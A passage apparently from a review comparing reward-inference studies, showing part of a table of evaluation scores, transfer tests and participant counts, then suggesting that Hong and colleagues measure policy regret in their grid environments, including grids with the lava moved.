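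| Scores | Log loss; cosine and return for driving | Squared parameter error | Held-out prediction and return | Regret and change in entropy |
| Inferred reward tested in new environments | No | No | Yes, on 100 maps | No |
| Real people | None | 10, pooled | 50, pooled | None |

Some of the gaps would take little work to fill. Hong and colleagues' reason for avoiding policy regret applies to their theorems but not to their experiments. They could measure policy regret in their three grids, and in new grids with the lava moved, using the rewards they have already inferred.
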